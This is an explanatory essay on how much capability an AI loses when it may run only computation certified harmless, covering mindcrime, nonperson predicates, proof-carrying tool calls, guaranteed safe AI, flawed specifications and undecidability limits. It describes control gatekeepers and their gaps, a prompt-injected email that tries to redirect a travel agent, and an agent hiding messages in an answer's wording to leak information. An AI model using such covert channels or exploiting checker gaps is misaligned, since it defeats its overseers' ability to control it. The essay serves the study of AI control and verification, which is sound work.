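# How much capability is lost when an AI may run only computation certified as harmless

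## What it means to run only certified computation

A certified-only agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) that may run a computation only after a separate procedure, the checker, has certified it as harmless. Computer security has long had a version of this rule, under which a machine runs only programs that come with evidence of their safety. Writers on AI safety arrived at a stricter version because they worried about harm in the computation itself. In both fields, a checker cautious enough to stop every harmful computation will also stop many harmless ones. An agent that loses those must find another route, work more slowly or leave the task undone. Whether anyone could keep to the rule while rivals ignored it depends on how much capability is lost this way.

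### How running a computation could do harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI safety, proposed the stricter version in *Nonperson Predicates*, a blog post of 27 December 2008. He worried that an AI told to model the world may form models of people that are themselves people. He compared this with astronomy, where predictions improved as models came to resemble what they described. Early astronomers predicted the planets with cycles and epicycles that looked little like the Solar System. Later ones used gravity to follow a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, accurately enough to infer that Neptune existed. An AI searching for the best predictions of human behaviour would likewise have reason to build close likenesses of people. Human behaviour includes talk about one's own experience, so a good enough model of a person, asked whether it is conscious, would answer yes for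 much the same reasons that the person does. Since an AI tries out hypotheses and drops the ones that fail, it might create and end trillions of such models.

Nick Bostrom uses the term "mindcrime" for moral harm that an AI does within its own processing, however well it behaves outwardly. Concern about mindcrime assumes that a computer program can have experiences. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) call this assumption the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that a system that implements the right computational structures can be conscious, whether it consists of neurons or silicon. A reader who rejects the thesis has no reason to fear mindcrime.

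The obvious route to mindcrime is modelling individual humans. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on a reference site for AI alignment, lists three others. An AI might simulate whole civilisations while reasoning about life elsewhere. Its most efficient subsystem for a routine job, such as allocating memory, might be a self-aware agent. Or it might run conscious versions of itself while considering changes to its own design. Even ordinary tasks can involve modelling a person. For example, following the instructions on a toaster oven involves guessing what their writer meant.

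One reply is that an efficient model would never contain a specific person, only probabilities spread over many possible people. Arbital grants that advanced AIs may work this way. Yudkowsky answered that an element marked "abstract" is still a working part of the computation, and that nobody knows that such a system has no experiences. This appeal to ignorance justifies caution but doesn't show how likely the harm is.

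Contributors to LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's post, use the wider term "computation hazard" for serious harms that can come merely from running a large computation. Mindcrime is one example, and another is a search that accidentally finds a program with its own aims. A third, mentioned on Arbital, is an AI that studies distant civilisations so closely that it ends up containing a model of a hostile superintelligence. Other safety proposals leave this class out. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) hold that an AI's computations endanger humans only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. On that view, inspecting the AI's actions is enough, but preventing mindcrime requires inspecting the computation before it starts.

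### The nonperson predicate

Yudkowsky's proposed remedy was a nonperson predicate, a test applied to a computation. In the 2008 version, the test returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 always means the computation is not a person. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) labels the 1 "Don't know" and the 0 "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless computations, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a person. Designing such a test is easier than developing a full theory of consciousness, because the designer needs to recognise only some of the things that are not conscious.

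An AI can use several such tests together. If none of them ever clears a computation that is a person, the AI may run anything that at least one of them clears. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick, crude test would clear the vast majority of what an AI needs, leaving slower, more specialised tests for models of people. Each new test can only add to what the AI may run, but a mistake in any of them could let harm through.

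Yudkowsky wrote that he had no nonperson predicate, or at least "no nontrivial ones". Trivial ones are easy to write. A test that answers "Don't know" to everything satisfies the safety condition, and so does his later example, "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person", but nobody could build anything with what these tests approve. He therefore added a second condition, that the predicate must pass enough useful computations to make a working, capable AI out of them. This second condition is what makes the problem hard, and how much capability is lost depends on how well it can be met.

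Meeting the condition depends on which programs the predicate approves as well as how many. According to Arbital, the predicate has to pass complex programs that do things like model humans acceptably or model future versions of the AI. These are the hardest programs for a cautious test to approve with confidence. A checker could approve 99% of computations and still reject the one that a negotiation or a medical diagnosis depends on. How many programs must pass also depends on what the AI is for. One research direction on Arbital's list is a predicate that passes just enough programs for a single "pivotal achievement", a feat with very large consequences. An agent built for that could do without most other abilities.

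Certification has to apply to a particular program rather than a subject matter. A model of gravity sounds innocent, but a large enough gravitational system could encode a computer that in turn encodes a person. Certification also has to come before the program runs, because running it to ask whether it feels conscious would reveal the harm only after it had happened. A commenter on the Arbital article pointed out that even without running a program, an elaborate enough analysis of it might create persons as a by-product.

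Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in the same discussion that the problem was so hard. He argued that an AI able to predict what Yudkowsky would say about a given computation could approve most useful work. It could ask a human about the borderline cases or avoid them, provided that doing so didn't hold it back much overall. Yudkowsky replied that predicting his verdicts might itself require simulating him in detail. He also expected an AI blocked from one way of modelling humans to turn to the next best way, whose models would also be unusually likely to be conscious. Much of the disagreement is about how much capability the restriction would sacrifice. If Christiano is right, most harmless, useful computations are easy to tell apart from the doubtful ones, and a rough test would rule out little useful work.

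Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that present language models are not conscious. He starts from the fact that a giant lookup table could reproduce a language model's inputs and outputs. If a theory implies that the model is conscious and the table is not, it classifies two systems with identical behaviour differently, which Hoel counts as a refutation. If it classifies them the same way, it depends only on behaviour, so no experiment could contradict it, and Hoel dismisses it as trivial. If the argument holds, a checker could approve a large class of systems at once with very little work. But it assumes that the true account of consciousness must be open to scientific test, which a cautious checker could hardly take for granted. It also does not cover systems that keep learning after deployment, so an AI that relied on it would have to give up such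 learning.

### Checkers, certificates and their errors

A *checker* examines a computation and either approves it or does not. A *certificate* is finite, machine-checkable evidence that a computation lacks a specified harm. It covers only that harm, so a proof that a program never overruns its memory doesn't show whether the program steals passwords. Certificates are often hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of its input. An untrusted AI can therefore search for certificates while a small trusted program checks them.

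A checker is *sound* if it never approves a harmful computation, and *complete* if it approves every harmless one. A *false rejection* is a harmless computation that the checker does not approve.

| | Checker approves | Checker does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Computation is harmless** | Useful work runs | False rejection |
| **Computation is harmful** | Harm runs; the checker is unsound | Harm stopped |

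The rocks checker is sound because it certifies almost nothing. For most questions about how programs behave, no checker can be both sound and complete. *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations* (2025), a study of a language used for blockchain programs, describes a simple example of a false rejection. A faulty block of code never runs because it is guarded by a condition that is always false, but the checker still rejects the program.

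*Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026), which evaluates tools that look for conflicts between parts of a program that run at the same time, notes that a common kind of analyser usually returns "unknown" for a bad program because it cannot substantiate a definite "false". For an agent limited to certified computation, the two results have nearly the same effect, because the agent may not run a harmless computation that receives either one.

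*Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) reports tests of Boogie, a widely used program verifier. The tests found no case in which Boogie accepted an incorrect program, but it rejected 65,347 correct ones, about 20% of the correct programs tested. That percentage is specific to one tool and one collection of test programs, so it can't be applied to an AI's reasoning. Many of the rejections seem to stem from missing annotations, the hints a programmer writes to help the verifier, so with more human work Boogie would have accepted some of those programs.

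### What a certificate can cover

Similar-sounding proposals differ in what they certify. Some certify a program before it runs. The classic method is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of safety that the receiver checks before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this requirement into hardware, so that a graphics processor could run only code with such a proof. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system from Amazon with a narrower aim, in which an agent writes new tools for itself. Each tool's type, a formal description that a compiler checks, lists the permissions the tool needs, and the surrounding software admits the tool only under permissions the agent already holds. This certifies that a new tool adds no authority, but it doesn't establish what harm the agent could do with the authority it already has.

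Other proposals certify an action before the agent takes it. In the scheme of Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an agent attaches a proof to every tool call, and a gatekeeper program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. Their example is a travel agent with a budget of 2,000 euros, a minimum hotel rating of 7 out of 10, and a passport that may go only to the consulate. When an email tricks the agent into sending the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists and nothing happens. For a call with input $i$ made in state $s$, the core of what the agent must prove is

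$$\forall s' : \; D(i, s, s') \Rightarrow C(s')$$

where $D$ is a model of the states $s'$ that the tool may bring about and $C$ is the contract. The proof has to hold for every state $s$ that fits what the agent can see, and the model must allow at least one outcome, since otherwise the formula would be true for no good reason. False rejections enter through $D$. Suppose the model allows for fees of up to 50 euros when the real fee is 5. A payment that would leave 20 euros in the budget is then harmless and impossible to certify.

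The Airlock does not inspect or restrict what the agent computes between calls. This spares the agent a great deal of checking, but the scheme therefore offers no protection against mindcrime. The same is true of *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), where a verifier confirms that a proposed action meets a policy after the agent's computation has already run, without repeating it.

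The hardest thing to certify is the internal processing of a trained neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers instead of readable instructions. Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models "far too messy" for easy verification. They propose letting networks discover algorithms, extracting those algorithms as ordinary code, and certifying the code. They expect no loss of performance because they think a network's advantage lies in learning, not in execution. This depends on the extraction succeeding, and they acknowledge that some of the necessary tools do not yet exist. The approach also leaves the discovery stage uncertified, which is acceptable to someone worried only about actions but not under Yudkowsky's rule, where the training run is itself a computation that needs approval.

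In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a broader family of designs that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. They too think such systems could remain competitive. But they want the world model to overestimate possible effects where feasible, and every overestimate prevents the verifier from approving some safe behaviour.

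### Four kinds of cost

The most visible loss is harmless work that the checker rejects. How much this matters depends on which computations are rejected and whether the agent can reach the same result by an approved route. Ciliberto and colleagues insist that any evaluation report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, so that "rejecting everything" does not count as a successful defence.

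*Overhead* is the extra time, tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) or computing power spent on checking or isolation, expressed as a multiple of what the unrestricted computation would use. Overhead can cause a safe call to be rejected. In the contract scheme, a proof stays valid for a limited number of system steps, and the call lapses if the agent takes too long to find one.

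Producing certificates also takes labour, which includes stating precisely what counts as harm, annotating programs and writing proofs. People have traditionally done this by hand, at great expense. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is now removing that expense. If they are right, part of the labour becomes computing overhead. The Boogie tests suggest that more labour can reduce rejections, so a low rejection rate means little unless we also know how much labour it took.

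Finally, an agent that may not run certain computations during training will not acquire the skills those computations would have taught. A log of rejected requests does not record this loss, because the agent never becomes able to make the requests. The loss could be large. For example, one research avenue Arbital suggests is an AI that models other minds only through a narrow class of agent models that its designers are fairly sure are not sentient. Such an AI would be poor at anything that requires understanding people.

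Together these drawbacks are one form of what AI safety researchers call the alignment tax, the extra expense or lost performance of a safe AI compared with an unsafe one. Nobody has measured it for a full certified-only agent, because no such agent exists. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their contracts hold and leave measuring useful work to later research. Any estimate therefore rests on analogues: programs that carry proofs, sandboxes (enclosures that let a program run but confine what it can touch), neural networks with proven limits on their behaviour, chatbots that refuse requests, and agents whose actions pass through a check. Most of these probably understate the loss, because they guard against harms that an engineer can define exactly, such as a memory error or an overspent budget, and a checker for something as poorly understood as personhood would have to reject far more.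 Older figures for the labour of proof, however, probably overstate what an AI would need, because people wrote the proofs then.

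## Choosing which harms the certificate must rule out

A certificate rules out only the harm it covers, so the choice of harm largely determines how much work an agent loses. Some harms can be defined exactly by what a machine does, and a programmer can usually rewrite harmless code until it can be proved free of them. Others depend on what happens in the world afterwards, or on whether a computation has experiences. A cautious checker has to reject more harmless work when the harm is harder to define precisely.

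### Harms defined by what the machine does

The easiest harm to rule out is an out-of-bounds memory access, in which a program reads or writes outside the block of memory it set aside. For an array of length $n$, the certificate has to show that every index $i$ the program uses satisfies $0 \le i < n$ on every possible run. This is harder to prove when the program gets its indices indirectly, for example by reading them from a file. A programmer can usually fix this by adding a line that checks that each index is within bounds before using it. The proof is then easy, and the program runs slightly slower but can still do the same tasks.

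A forbidden operation is nearly as easy to define. The certificate has to show that no run of the program reaches, say, the instruction that opens a network connection. Programs that assemble their commands while running are hard to certify, because those commands don't appear in the code. But most of the loss comes from defining the harm as an operation that also has harmless uses. Opening a connection isn't harmful in itself, so banning it to prevent harms such as data theft also blocks every legitimate download.

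To prove that a program keeps a secret, one has to compare different runs of it. Suppose the program takes a public input $x$ and a secret $s$, and an outsider observes $O(x, s)$. The strict requirement is

$$O(x, s_1) = O(x, s_2) \quad \text{for all } x, s_1, s_2$$

so that changing the secret never changes what the outsider sees. This is exact, and it forbids a great deal. A login page violates it, since turning away a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else. A hospital that publishes its average length of stay violates it too, if the patients' records are the secret. Someone therefore has to decide how much may leak, and to whom. $O$ also has to include everything the outsider can measure. If it leaves out how long the program took, the certificate can be perfectly valid while the secret escapes through the timing.

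An agent might also leak information on purpose by hiding a message in the wording of an innocent answer. Advocates of certified AI have suggested requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The agent could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for finding the prime factors of a number, but it would rule out nearly all writing, design and planning, where many answers are acceptable. A looser rule could cap the information conveyed by the agent's choice of answer, but it would still let short messages through.

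### Physical damage and guaranteed safe AI

Whether an action injures someone depends on the world outside the machine, so a certificate against injury needs a description of that world. In guaranteed safe AI, the family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, this description is called the *world model*, and it is used to predict what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The *safety specification* defines, in the same terms, which effects are acceptable. If the verifier can't prove that the AI always meets the specification, it may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

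In the self-driving car example, the specification is a ranked set of driving rules. The world model covers the car's own parts, the surrounding traffic, the weather and the people nearby. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller core of safety rules. Nobody has to formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, because the rules apply to the movement of the whole car. This makes the specification much easier to write when the harm is a collision.

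"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would give. World models range from having no model, through simulators learned from data that nobody can inspect, to causal models that experts have fully audited and models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics. Specifications range from a panel of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything humans want. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

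People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They suggest listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the verifier to establish safety for each one. This keeps the model readable but makes more actions impossible to certify. If the set includes a pedestrian stepping into the road at any instant, a car can't be certified to pass a busy pavement at normal speed. A smaller set lets the car drive, but the guarantee no longer holds if somebody does something outside it.

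Errors in the model also accumulate. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe over $n$ steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps and about 37% for a thousand. An agent that must stay above 99% could take ten steps before it needed a new certificate. The assurance is therefore weakest for long projects, unless someone can break them into short stretches that each end in a safe state.

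It is hard to specify which harms to rule out. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Designers can use a measurable stand-in for harm, but an AI that optimises hard against a stand-in tends to find cases where it doesn't match the real harm. Or they can choose a condition that guarantees safety but also excludes some safe AIs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI with no incentive to influence the external world or learn about it. Such an AI might well be safe, but it couldn't do tasks that involve acting in the world, such as booking a train ticket.

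### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that designs of this kind haven't solved the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis and likes formal verification in general, points out that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world well enough, and might do better to spend that time studying the threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also argues against replacing neural networks with verified software. The talk supports using explicit software where it does the job better, but Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to stay ahead at the things it does best, which would leave those tasks to unverified systems.

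Other critics stress that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, for instance, but the guarantee covered bugs in the code, not the descent itself or a faulty transistor. These critics add that the AI threats people fear most act through human bodies and minds, and that nobody has a complete model of these or the measurements needed to start building one. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) notes that even a model that predicts well may not be safe to plan with, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or the execution of a plan.

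Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that a world model can be cautious without being exact. If damage starts at 60 degrees, a model that only places the temperature below 50 is good enough. They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down. Finally, they argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because the AI's own model might be accurate but unreadable, and people need a readable model to audit the certificate.

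Defenders of the proposal also charge that critics attack stronger claims than the original paper made. On DNA synthesis, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and others objected that it would require simulating an entire human body for years. The charge is fair for one of the paper's near-term examples, a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, because a machine could meet that standard by comparing each order with a list that a biosafety board has approved. But the paper also describes an agent that verifies whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, which is much closer to what the critics called impossible.

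The modest versions are feasible because they reject more. An approved list allows routine orders but blocks every new sequence, including those that researchers most want to try. Defenders have also suggested checking whether any protein that a sequence encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. This check doesn't require simulating the human body, but they acknowledge that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies. The critics' doubts apply mainly to precise certificates. Crude ones look achievable, but an agent restricted by them would get less useful work done.

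Advocates recommend the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems with well-understood science. They don't offer it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The published exchange contains no estimate of how much valuable work falls within the recommended areas. An agent confined to those areas probably couldn't do most of what people now ask of a general assistant.

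The largest public effort in this area, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has also changed course. ARIA set it up partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its applications start with cybersecurity, where many harms have exact definitions. Ammann expects AI to take over much of the proving, after which trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If so, choosing the harm badly will still do damage even when proofs are easier to produce.

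### Minds inside the computation

Suffering within the computation is the hardest harm on the list to define. The certificate would have to establish that no part of the computation, at any level, has experiences that matter morally. Without an accepted theory of consciousness, the checker would have to be a nonperson predicate, a test that clears a computation only if it is definitely not a person and may reject some that are harmless.

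Predicting people is the most valuable kind of computation suspected of being harmful. *Mindcrime introduction*, another Arbital article, gives the example of a man named Fred, whose model may become more like him as it becomes more accurate. An agent deciding whether to offer Fred a refund could consult a table of past refunds, which any checker would certify. It would predict better with a model of Fred's beliefs and annoyance, but that model is harder to certify. The most valuable programs are thus the hardest to certify, and there is no particular reason for this to be true when the certificate only has to rule out memory errors.

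An AI's models of its own successors raise a similar problem. To improve its design, the AI has to predict how a new version would behave, and the most direct way is to run it. The new version is likely to be at least as mind-like as the old one, and a certificate for the old version doesn't cover any parts the new one adds. A proof that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old routine could make a trial run of the whole system unnecessary, but no such proof is available for a new way of reasoning. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* lists, as a possible requirement, a nonperson predicate that can screen every potential self-modification and subprogram without leaving loopholes.

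That article is mainly about banning an AI from modelling minds, except with an approved class of simple models. An AI under this ban could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. But it would understand little about its programmers or itself, which rules out many obvious ways of finding out what people want from it. The ban is also hard to enforce, because the AI would have to notice every time it was modelling a human. This includes modelling things that humans partly affect, such as prices or traffic. Human monitors could approve each new subject instead, but they couldn't keep up with an AI that started a new one every second. A commenter on the article predicted a "massive efficacy hit" and thought it would be shocking if people accepted it for the sake of safety.

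In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more research on AI that works without models of people, and they describe what such AI would lose. If it were asked to design a mass transit system for a new city, for example, it would be hard even to state the task without some model of the human passengers. Making a vague request exact normally depends on understanding the person who made it. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. For some tasks, imitating human thought may be the best method. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing could still be done without human models, but they add that it is unclear how to turn success at these into a better future without some account of what people value.

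They also see a benefit that partly offsets the lost capability. An AI with no model of its reviewers can't tailor a bad transit plan to please them, so their approval is better evidence that the plan is good. Reviewers could then trust its work after less checking.

An argument from information, made by critics of the idea, suggests that the loss would still be large. Suppose it takes $k$ bits of information to single out the behaviour people want from everything an AI could do, with each bit halving the remaining possibilities. An AI with only $j$ of those bits is left with $2^{k-j}$ candidates, so ten missing bits leave 1,024. A general instruction such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits. Most of the rest is knowledge of what humans want, and an AI with this knowledge already has a model of humans, at least implicitly. The argument doesn't show that this model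 must be conscious, but it suggests that banning all models of people would reduce capability far more than banning only detailed ones.

An agent might do best to model people crudely, as in guaranteed safe AI, using a list of possible actions instead of a simulated mind. Such a list is easy to certify as free of mindcrime, though it predicts poorly. Yudkowsky expects the pressure for accurate models to turn up flaws in any nonperson predicate. If he is right, designers would need to leave a wide margin between the models they allow and the ones they fear, and they would wrongly reject any useful, harmless models that fall within it.

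### When the check does the harm

A checker for minds might itself create a person while analysing a program, a difficulty that the other checkers mostly avoid. Butnaru, the commenter who warned of this, showed that it leads to a regress. Let $\Pi$ be the set of programs that could create a person when run, and let $S$ be a checker that approves a program $\pi$ only if $\pi$ is outside $\Pi$. Applying $S$ to $\pi$ means running another program, $S(\pi)$, and someone has to know that $S(\pi)$ is outside $\Pi$ before running it. Checking this with $S(S(\pi))$ raises the same question about $S(S(\pi))$, and so on without end. A sufficiently elaborate $S$ might even create a person while examining a program that would have been harmless to run.

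Memory errors don't have this problem, because reading a faulty program doesn't trigger the fault. Simulating a car crash doesn't hurt anyone either, unless the simulation models the passengers in great detail.

The regress would stop if someone could establish, once and for all, that $S$ never creates a person whatever program it receives:

$$\forall \pi : \; S(\pi) \notin \Pi$$

This seems plausible for a checker that does only simple, limited operations, such as comparing a program with a list of approved forms or checking a supplied proof line by line. But such a checker can approve only programs that are simple or come with a proof, and something has to find that proof. For most harms, an untrusted AI can search for it. If the harm is mindcrime, the search also needs approval, because looking for a proof about a detailed model of Fred may involve reasoning about Fred in just as much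 detail.

### Naming the harm too narrowly or too broadly

If the formal specification defines harm too narrowly, it allows some unacceptable behaviours, and harmful computation gets certified. If it defines harm too broadly, it excludes some acceptable behaviours. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an environment for testing how well AI writes specifications, notes that a correct program may then fail to verify.

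A specification that is too narrow makes certification appear to sacrifice little capability. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The verifier can't detect the mistake because it isn't given the original request. The paper's test set includes 182 requests deliberately paired with mismatched specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the verifier accepts all 182 programs.

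High approval rates can therefore mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for a set of simple coding tasks, following an earlier research group's method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when the program finishes, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately stated specification. The lack of postconditions reflects the method, whose example prompt had none either, and a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. Even so, the 99.1% approval rate is almost no evidence that the programs do what somebody asked for.

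The same researchers built a stricter system that releases only programs whose proofs refer to a stated specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. A failed test doesn't prove that the specification was wrong, but the specification is the natural thing to suspect when the proof has passed. If a certified-only agent appears to lose almost no capability, its designers should first test the checker on some known harmful cases.

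A definition that is too broad is easier to notice, because people see it reject work they know is harmless. But a single specification can have both faults. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes one that a language model wrote for a small program that changes the case of letters. It rejected valid inputs such as a plus sign, and it allowed any result for most of the inputs it accepted. Relaxing it in response to complaints about the plus sign would not have fixed the other fault. A verifier accepted this specification, and would also have accepted an empty one.

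Both mistakes are common when models write specifications unaided. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) tested conditions that models inserted at points inside a program. Conditions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small and now old model, scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs and 0.26 for catching versions of the program with deliberately added faults. Stronger models should do better, but a checker that enforced conditions like these would block much sound work and miss most faults.

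Amster and colleagues' tool looks for both mistakes by translating the specification back into English. One model translates without seeing the original request, so the request can't influence its translation, and a second model compares the two English texts. In one case the request was to remove the first element of an array, and the translation showed that the specification removed the last. On the Dafny examples, the tool accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications and caught 94.5% of the defective ones. The tool is a learned checker and proves nothing, so a certificate that depends on it is only as reliable as those figures. At those rates, about one faithful specification in twelve would be sent back for needless revision, and about one defective specification in eighteen would be put into use, where every proof based on it would still pass the proof checker.

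## What every sound checker must reject

Suppose harm is perfectly defined as a single operation, such as opening a safe, and a program is harmless if it never performs that operation. Any sound checker for this harm will still reject some harmless programs, however well it is designed and however long it runs. This follows from a 1930s result about what any procedure can establish about programs. But an agent need not lose much useful work as a result, and for some harms it can lose almost none.

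### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish on that input or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can always answer this correctly in a finite time.

Suppose a program $D$ solved the halting problem, so that it always predicted correctly whether a given program would finish on a given input. A programmer could use $D$ to write a program $G$ whose input is the text of another program. $G$ uses $D$ to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. If $D$ predicts that it would finish, $G$ goes into an endless loop. If $D$ predicts that it would run forever, $G$ stops at once. When $G$ receives its own text, it therefore loops forever if $D$ predicts that it will finish, and stops if $D$ predicts that it will run forever. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so it cannot solve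 the halting problem.

If a program finishes, anyone can confirm this by running it, and the number of steps it took is a certificate that other people can check. But no sound system of machine-checkable certificates can cover every program that runs forever. Suppose one did. We could then take any program and alternate between running it and searching through all possible certificates that it never finishes. Eventually either the program would stop or we would find a certificate. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

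Turing's result rules out only a method that works for every program, so individual cases can still be simple. For example, a short proof shows that a one-line program that jumps back to its own beginning runs forever.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that the same obstacle affects nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem implies that if some programs have a certain property of visible behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

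The proof starts with a silent program, which runs forever and never does anything visible. Suppose it has the property, and let $q$ be a program that lacks it. For any computation $M$, a programmer can write a program that runs $M$ out of sight and, if $M$ finishes, behaves exactly like $q$. This new program lacks the property if $M$ finishes, but has it if $M$ never does, because it then looks the same as the silent program. A procedure that could decide the property would therefore also decide whether $M$ finishes, which is the halting problem. If the silent program lacks the property, the same argument works with a $q$ that has it.

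The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. A checker can easily determine whether the code contains the instruction that opens the safe, and it is sound if it approves only programs without that instruction. It is incomplete because it also rejects programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

### Solve this puzzle, then open the safe

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper has an exact definition of what is forbidden, can read the code, and has no time limit. Each approval requires a certificate, and the search for one may never end. The programs have no limit on time or memory.

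The proof that such a checker can't be both sound and complete takes five steps:

1. Take any computation $M$ and treat it as a puzzle that is solved if $M$ finishes.
2. Write a program $p_M$ that runs $M$ internally and opens the safe if $M$ finishes. It does nothing else.
3. By construction, $p_M$ is harmless exactly when $M$ never finishes.
4. Suppose a sound checker approved every harmless program. Its certificate for $p_M$ would then also be a certificate that $M$ never finishes, and every computation that runs forever would have one.
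5. No sound system of certificates covers every computation that runs forever, so no such checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction in 2021 to argue that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained. The construction applies equally to a simple checker for simple programs. Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle proves that a randomised checker with at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each program could be turned into an ordinary checker that is always right, which the five steps rule out.

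The puzzle can be a famous one, such as Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it ever found an exception. The program is short and easy to read, and it is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle let it run for a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. This doesn't certify the program as harmless, because the next number could be an exception.

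Mathematical progress can make such a program certifiable. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of primes, can also be restated as a claim that a program can test one whole number at a time. Nobody could have certified a program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample until November 2026, when the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof that a machine can check, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The program was harmless all along and perhaps only a few dozen lines long, but certifying it took 167 years of mathematics and a proof that fills a library of roughly 17 million lines of code.

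### Which promises evidence can confirm

Opening the safe violates *safety*, which here means only that a program never does a forbidden thing. Pérez-Acle also considers two properties that are harder to certify. *Confidentiality* requires a program to publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives, and *response* requires it to eventually answer every possible input.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every harmless program? |
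|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same thing for both secrets | No | No |
| Response: answer every input eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only within a time limit | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as the run |

A breach of safety always shows up eventually, because the safe opens at some particular step. Some leaks show up too, as when one run publishes a 3 where the other publishes a 5. But suppose one run has published a 0 and the other hasn't published anything yet. The second run may still publish the same 0, or it may never publish anything, which would reveal which secret it received. Telling these cases apart can be as hard as the halting problem. For the response requirement, an answer to one input is no evidence about the next, and an input that never gets an answer looks just like one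 that is taking a long time. A device that could solve the halting problem would settle safety, but the other two requirements would remain undecidable.

Pérez-Acle explains all three cases with a general theorem. Evidence can confirm every program in a category only if a finite record of visible events can permanently establish that a program belongs there, and a machine can list the records that do so. "Opened the safe" meets this condition, but "never opens the safe" and "answers every input" don't.

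The theorem suggests that a checker can certify a rule in every case if the rule requires a visible act. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" is one example, because nothing the program does later can undo the publication. But such a rule is only a substitute for the prohibition that people usually care about, since a program could publish its statement and then open the safe.

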